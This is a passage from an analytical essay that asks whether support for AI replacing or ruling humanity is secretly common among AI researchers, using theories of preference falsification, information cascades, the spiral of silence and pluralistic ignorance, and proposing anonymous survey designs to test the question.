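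Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Ball also has a professional interest in the subject. He belongs to an OpenAI team that studies how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). He may well believe everything he said at Harvard, but it also benefits his employer.

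Anthropic has just as much reason to deny the charge, because handover is unpopular and the company now has public shareholders. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of letting AI make decisions, because they fear it is feeding the public backlash. Any AI company in this position would say it wanted humans to stay in control, whatever its staff thought, so the public statements are weak evidence of private opinion at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

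### How an estimate of handoverism changed

Teslo also estimates, according to Parekh, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view in favour of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. The versions she describes range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to being resigned to one as a way to avoid something worse.

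Two weeks after Parekh, Williams repeated the estimate as the share of the AI safety community that *supports* handover, which would exclude people merely resigned to it. A reader who then confused handover with replacement could conclude that a third of AI safety researchers want humanity gone. Teslo's own impression was that successionism is uncommon.

Williams has other reasons for thinking that support for handover is widespread. In an earlier article, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), he argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing control of the future to AI. He calls handoverism mainstream within the movement. That could be true even if hardly any effective altruists would accept human extinction, which many of them have spent years trying to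 prevent.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether AI researchers think replacement would be good or acceptable. The best-known surveys of the field ask how likely a disaster is. In its third survey since 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put it at 5% or more.

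People who work on preventing such disasters give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a similar question, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

Both questions asked how likely an outcome was, not whether respondents wanted it. A researcher who dreads extinction and one who would welcome a worthy successor could both answer 25%. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expected everyone to die could give the same high probability as someone who looked forward to a benevolent AI ruling over contented humans forever.

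Researchers could answer four separate questions instead: whether AI will replace humanity, whether anyone could prevent it, whether it would be acceptable, and whether it would be good. The last two would need a description of the successors and what happened to the humans. A fifth question, about an AI that governs people for their own benefit, would keep handoverists from being counted as successionists. An independent organisation would have to run the survey, because employees might not trust their own company to keep their answers private.

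Even then, the result would depend on who replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. A survey about replacement would probably put off even more people, and those who declined might not be typical of researchers as a whole.

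Suppose that 1,000 of those 20,000 researchers, or 5%, would accept replacement. If 30% of these 1,000 replied because the subject fascinated them, but only 15% of everyone else did, they would make up 9.5% of the replies. If they were nervous and only 7.5% of them replied, they would make up 2.6%. The organisers could reduce this problem by inviting people to a general survey about the future of AI that included the questions about replacement, so that nobody decided whether to take part because of that subject alone.

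## Why would someone who favours replacement keep quiet?

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many of them there are. His theory explains why some revolutions take the world by surprise. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as stable and the Shah's position as very secure, but the monarchy fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

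Successionists might be hiding their view in the same way, and they might not know how many others share it. But fear is only one possible reason for their silence.

### What a speaker weighs

Someone deciding what to say in public might consider how it will affect the outcome, what it will do to her reputation, and how uncomfortable it would be to lie. Kuran leaves out the outcome, because one ordinary person's opinion has almost no influence on which side wins. That leaves

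value of taking a position = effect on reputation + comfort of being honest.

In his model, taking a position helps a person's reputation more when more people publicly support it. She feels less of the comfort of being honest the further her stated position is from the one she holds.

Suppose a colleague at an AI company asks Farid over lunch whether it would matter if wise and happy machines took humanity's place. Farid thinks it would be good. Being honest is worth 3 to him, but he expects to lose 5 from his colleagues' disapproval, so he says it would be terrible. Greta has the same job and expects to lose as much, but she feels much more strongly. Being honest is worth 8 to her, so she says it would be good. If several people at the table had already agreed with her, Farid might lose only 2, and he would speak up too.

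The first people to speak are therefore likely to be those who care most or have least to lose. Kuran uses the same reasoning to explain why some of the Shah's supporters kept supporting him at great risk even after he had fallen. So outspoken successionists are a poor guide to what silent ones think. Someone who knows the view only from Druggan's posts may assume that Farid agrees with Druggan, when Farid's version is milder.

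Kuran's model doesn't fit Farid perfectly, because it assumes that everyone publicly takes one side or the other. Farid can usually stay silent, since hardly anyone asks. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a passage from Kuran's later book in which a person's public preference is whatever he ends up conveying to others. If Farid's colleagues assume that he shares the ordinary view, he conveys a false preference without telling a lie. This is easier for him than lying, so silence among friends could be common even if few people lie to pollsters.

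The model also fits powerful people less well, because a founder who decides what her company builds can affect the outcome. She might state her view to win others over, or hide it to avoid attention from regulators.

### Ten people with the same opinion

If ten people at one company all think a worthy AI could rightly replace humanity, each may wait to say so until a certain number of the others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter calls this number a person's threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks.

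Suppose ten people each need a certain number of others to speak before they will, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person needs no one else, so she speaks. The second needs one other speaker, so she speaks next. The third needs two, and so on, until all ten have spoken.

Suppose the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has taken out a mortgage and is more worried about her job. The first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. A visitor would hear ten successionists in the first case and one in the second, although private opinion is the same.

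The silence in the second case is fragile. If a prominent outsider said the same thing, the two people with a threshold of 2 would have heard two speakers and would join in, and the rest would follow in turn. Kuran thinks a regime that looks unshakeable can fall this way after a minor shock. In his 1991 paper *Now out of Never*, he applied the idea to the end of communism in Eastern Europe. He argues that people there hid their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

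Musk's October 2026 post about the biological bootloader was a little like the prominent outsider's remark. It doesn't seem to have prompted a rush of AI employees to say they agreed. That counts slightly against the idea that companies are full of successionists waiting for one more person to speak up. But the post was vague, and the hostile replies may have made any silent successionists more cautious.

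A cascade can reveal only people who already hold the view, unless it also converts others. If ten of a thousand employees favour replacement, a cascade that converts no one can reveal at most those ten, or 1% of the staff.

### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process in 1974. According to Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*, she believed that people's willingness to express an opinion depends on how they perceive public opinion. People who think they are outnumbered fear isolation and say less. Others then hear the opinion less often and conclude that fewer people hold it than they thought, so more of those who do hold it stop voicing it.

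The theory describes a change over time, but few researchers have tested it that way. Matthes did in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, using three rounds of a survey on unemployment. He compared changes in how people perceived the climate of opinion with changes in how readily they expressed their views, and the results supported the theory.

People are usually only slightly more likely to express an opinion when they see support for it. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived support and speaking up. As a rough illustration, if half of a group felt that opinion was on their side and half of the group spoke up, this correlation would mean that 55% of those who felt supported spoke, compared with 45% of those who didn't. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

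It reached 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues (ones they experience directly, such as rising prices). In the same illustration, 67% of those who felt supported would speak, and 33% of the others would. Nobody has experienced replacement, so the larger figure may not apply to it. But Farid would mind disapproval most from family and friends, and the subject is less remote for someone who builds AI all day.

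A correlation of this kind can't show that seeing support makes people speak, because people who talk freely may also find out who agrees with them, or just assume that others do. Successionism has far fewer open defenders than most political opinions, so the effect on successionists could be much larger than average. Still, an effect of the usual size could not keep a common view hidden. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees favoured replacement and only a third of them told their friends, that would still be about 100 people.

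### What Saudi men thought of their neighbours

People can also be wrong about what the majority thinks, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied an example in Saudi Arabia, where few women work outside the home and husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives do.

In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters guessed too low.

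The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of those who had not seen the figures, 23% chose the service. Seeing the figures raised that share by nine percentage points. The increase came entirely from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

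The effect was still present when the researchers telephoned three to five months later. By then, about 16% of the wives of men who had seen the figures had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and gave half of them a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Support was 80% in the list experiment, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. So these men were honest in an anonymous survey but hadn't told each other what they thought. In another survey, most men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men had by far the largest misperceptions.

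*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working. But the results were very different for questions about how women's work affects the family. People can evidently misjudge what others think of a general principle without making the same mistake about what others think of its consequences.

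The public probably isn't secretly relaxed about replacement in the same way. Researchers found the Saudi majority as soon as they asked an anonymous question. When Coleman and colleagues asked online about human extinction, 6.8% called it good. Their question didn't mention a worthy successor, but if an unrecognised majority were relaxed about replacement, the figure ought to have been higher.

Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible within an AI company, and it could hide either view. Perhaps one employee in ten would accept replacement, and each thinks they are the only one. Or perhaps most employees want humans to stay in charge but believe their colleagues have given up on that. Teslo writes that many people she has met in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. In a group like that, the people who object might be the ones who keep quiet.

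### What a successionist risks by speaking

Unlike an unpopular opinion about tax, Farid's implies that his listeners and their children could be replaced by something better without great loss. Even if he adds that nobody should harm them, they may wonder how much he cares whether they live, because people judge a speaker's character by his opinions. One commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism* wrote that people in the industry who openly want to replace the human race "are a danger to the human race".

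Farid needs several minutes to explain that the successors would have to be conscious and happy, and that humanity would dwindle by choice. A hostile listener can leave out those conditions and repeat only that he favours replacing humanity with AI. Even if Farid expects his friends to understand him, he can't control what they tell others.

His employer has reasons to object whether or not his managers agree with him. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes human control as part of the company's "core belief". An OpenAI employee who argued for replacement the next day would have made the company look insincere. Politicians who oppose replacement could also use his views against the company. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said God gave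 dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Yet AI employees sometimes say very unwelcome things under their own names. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, calmly explained that almost every human would become permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with him and everyone else developing AI, but that the anger needn't worry him, because "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

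Lin was predicting job losses, not human replacement, and he didn't say he welcomed them. But his remark fits Kuran's account, in which a speaker cares about the people who can reward or punish him. Someone who spends all his time with other AI researchers may see little risk in a statement that would horrify a stranger. The risk is greater than it seems, because strangers may hear the statement too, as they did when Lin's interview went viral.

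Vague language is safer than open support. A successionist can call replacement "inevitable", which sounds like a forecast, or call AI "the next step" in evolution, which sounds like praise but doesn't mention what happens to humans. If anyone objects, he can say he was only making a prediction. Kulveit describes a related habit of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then using it to support the bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default would be good.

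Critics are suspicious of words like "inevitable" because they make it easy to hide approval of replacement. But Marta and Owen, who don't want replacement at all, would naturally use the word too. A listener can find out whether a speaker approves only by asking a further question, such as whether he would stop replacement if he could.

### Why the view might appeal to AI developers

Kulveit is mainly interested in how successionism spreads. He believes the view is false and dangerous, but he tries to explain its appeal without relying on that belief.

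He describes several tensions among people close to AI. Most of those building it know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They can foresee machines surpassing the skills and achievements people value, which is sad even if nothing goes wrong. Catastrophe is dreadful to think about, and few people want to be on the losing side of history. After centuries of useful inventions, people have learned to see progress as good, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI. He expects these tensions to be greatest for those who work on advanced AI or know people who do, and to grow as such AI gets closer.

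A story in which the builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future turns out well would relieve all of this. Kulveit thinks people assemble such stories from ideas they already have. Many feel guilty about how humans have treated animals and the planet. Many admire the campaigns that extended rights to despised groups, so they find the accusation that they are prejudiced against digital minds somewhat persuasive. Others like to see AIs as our children, who should naturally inherit the world. People combine these ideas in conversation and repeat the combinations that bring the most relief. Chatbots may help, though Kulveit thinks they tend to spread milder ideas about partnership between humans and AI.

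Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. This is a good objection, because a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit also supports his account with examples rather than measurements, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

If this account is right, it would help explain how the view could be popular inside the industry and almost unheard outside it. People can take comfort in a story without announcing it publicly. A researcher can share it with friends who feel the same strain, and have no reason to mention it to anyone who doesn't.

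But the account also gives a reason to expect few successionists. Kulveit lists other beliefs that relieve the tension, such as that it is better if the good guys build advanced AI, that safety researchers need to be close to the work, or that the risk isn't very high. Successionism offers similar comfort but is much less socially acceptable, so most people who need a comforting story will presumably choose one of the others. Kulveit calls it a less common result.

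A survey could test the idea by comparing people who build advanced AI with academics who understand it equally well but don't build it. Kulveit's account implies that more of the builders would accept replacement. Following people who leave the industry would be a better test, because they might lose the belief once they no longer needed it. Even then, some builders might have joined an AI company because they already held the belief.

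### Rival explanations

Support for replacement may simply be rare, which would explain the silence without assuming that anyone is afraid to speak. If 1% of people hold the view, most of us will seldom hear it even if all of them speak freely.

People who favour replacement may also see no point in arguing for it. Kuran leaves the outcome out of his model because one person can't change it. If Greta thinks that no number of people could change it, she has even less to gain by speaking up. She might welcome replacement as she welcomes spring, without feeling any need to campaign for it. A little awkwardness would then be enough to keep her quiet. Not everyone who thinks replacement is inevitable stays quiet, though. Sutton has spent years telling audiences that succession is inevitable, and he still tries to persuade them to welcome it.

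Or people may not have thought it through. Someone might accept every premise of Shiller's argument and never have put them together. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's ideas, points out that people who never hear a view may never think of it. So if fear keeps one generation quiet, the next could grow up without forming the opinion.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what researchers would find.

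| Why people are silent | Anonymous surveys | Closed meetings | Sudden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are afraid | More support than people admit under their own names | Many people admit to the view once they trust the group | A rush of open support after a few respected people speak |
| Few hold the view | Little support, however private the survey | The same few people speak up each time | Little change, or slow growth as advocates win converts |
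| They see no point in arguing | About the same support with and without anonymity | People mention the view casually and don't argue for it | Supporters start to argue once it looks possible to stop AI |
| They have no settled view | Answers vary with the wording and from month to month | People follow whoever speaks first | Swings in either direction that soon fade |

More than one explanation could be true at once. If 4% of AI researchers favoured replacement and half of them hid it, the view would be both rare and often hidden.

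The evidence from private conversations is mixed. The researcher who accepted human extinction at a symposium where most speakers were anonymous might have been afraid to say so elsewhere, but we would also expect one such remark if the view were rare. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone spoke "surprisingly casually". He didn't sound afraid, and he didn't want this outcome, so his resignation is better evidence that people stop arguing about what they think is inevitable than that they secretly approve of it.

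There are at least three possible explanations for Peter Thiel's pause: he may have been hiding a view, working out how to qualify one, or discovering that he didn't have one. What he said next suggests he was looking for a way to qualify his answer. Torres (2025) reports in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that straight after saying yes, Thiel called for technology to transform people's hearts and minds as well as their bodies. Torres finds that vision alarming in itself, but Thiel stated it openly.

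A sudden change in what people say would be more informative than any of these remarks, but it would be easy to misread. *Now out of never* describes how people who join a growing movement late claim to have supported it all along. If successionism became fashionable in 2028, many new supporters would say they had privately believed it for years. Some would be telling the truth, but others would be misremembering their past opinions in a flattering way. Kuran warns that historians face a similar problem, because a revolution is easy to explain once it has happened.

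Researchers could avoid relying on memory by running the same anonymous survey before and after any such change. Suppose 8% of AI researchers say in an anonymous survey in 2027 that they accept replacement, but only 1% say so openly. If open support rises to 7% by 2029 while the anonymous figure stays at 8%, most of the people who newly spoke up had probably been hiding their view. If instead both figures rise from 1% to 7% over the same period, advocates have probably persuaded people. A survey run only after the change could not distinguish these two cases.

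A serious attempt to ban superintelligence would be another useful test. Greta has no reason to argue for replacement while she believes it is certain, but she would have one if governments looked likely to prevent it. If many people share her view and have kept quiet only because they saw no need to speak, a realistic ban should lead many of them to speak up. If hardly anyone defends replacement even then, the view is probably either rare or held by people who are afraid to say so. Telling which would require anonymous surveys.

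### Treating silence as proof

Some critics of Silicon Valley write as if they already know what its leaders secretly want. When Musk posted about the bootloader, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied with a remark about a mask, which Torres quotes. In another article, Torres writes that most followers of Silicon Valley's dominant worldview think posthumans should replace our species, some of them only "implicitly". These critics can cite public statements, so their case doesn't rest on silence alone. But an implicit belief is very hard to disprove, because someone who holds it may sincerely deny it.

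The idea that people hide their support for replacement can easily become a theory that nothing could refute. Someone who believes that most AI researchers secretly favour replacement can interpret silence as fear, denial as lying, and one researcher's admission as revealing what the rest secretly think. If every possible response is taken to confirm the theory, none of them is evidence for it.

A person's silence is slight evidence that they don't favour replacement. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees favour it, and that five of them say so while 45 hide it. Of the 995 employees who haven't spoken in favour, 45 are supporters, which is about 4.5%, compared with 5% of the whole company. Silence lowers the probability of support whatever the numbers, as long as some supporters speak openly and nobody else pretends to be one. If supporters are very frightened, silence is almost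 no evidence, but it still doesn't make support more likely.

Anyone who suspects widespread hidden support should therefore say in advance what evidence would change their mind. That evidence might be an independent, anonymous survey at several AI companies in which fewer than 2% of employees accepted replacement and a list experiment gave a similarly low figure. Someone who would dismiss that result as more concealment isn't relying on evidence about what AI researchers think.
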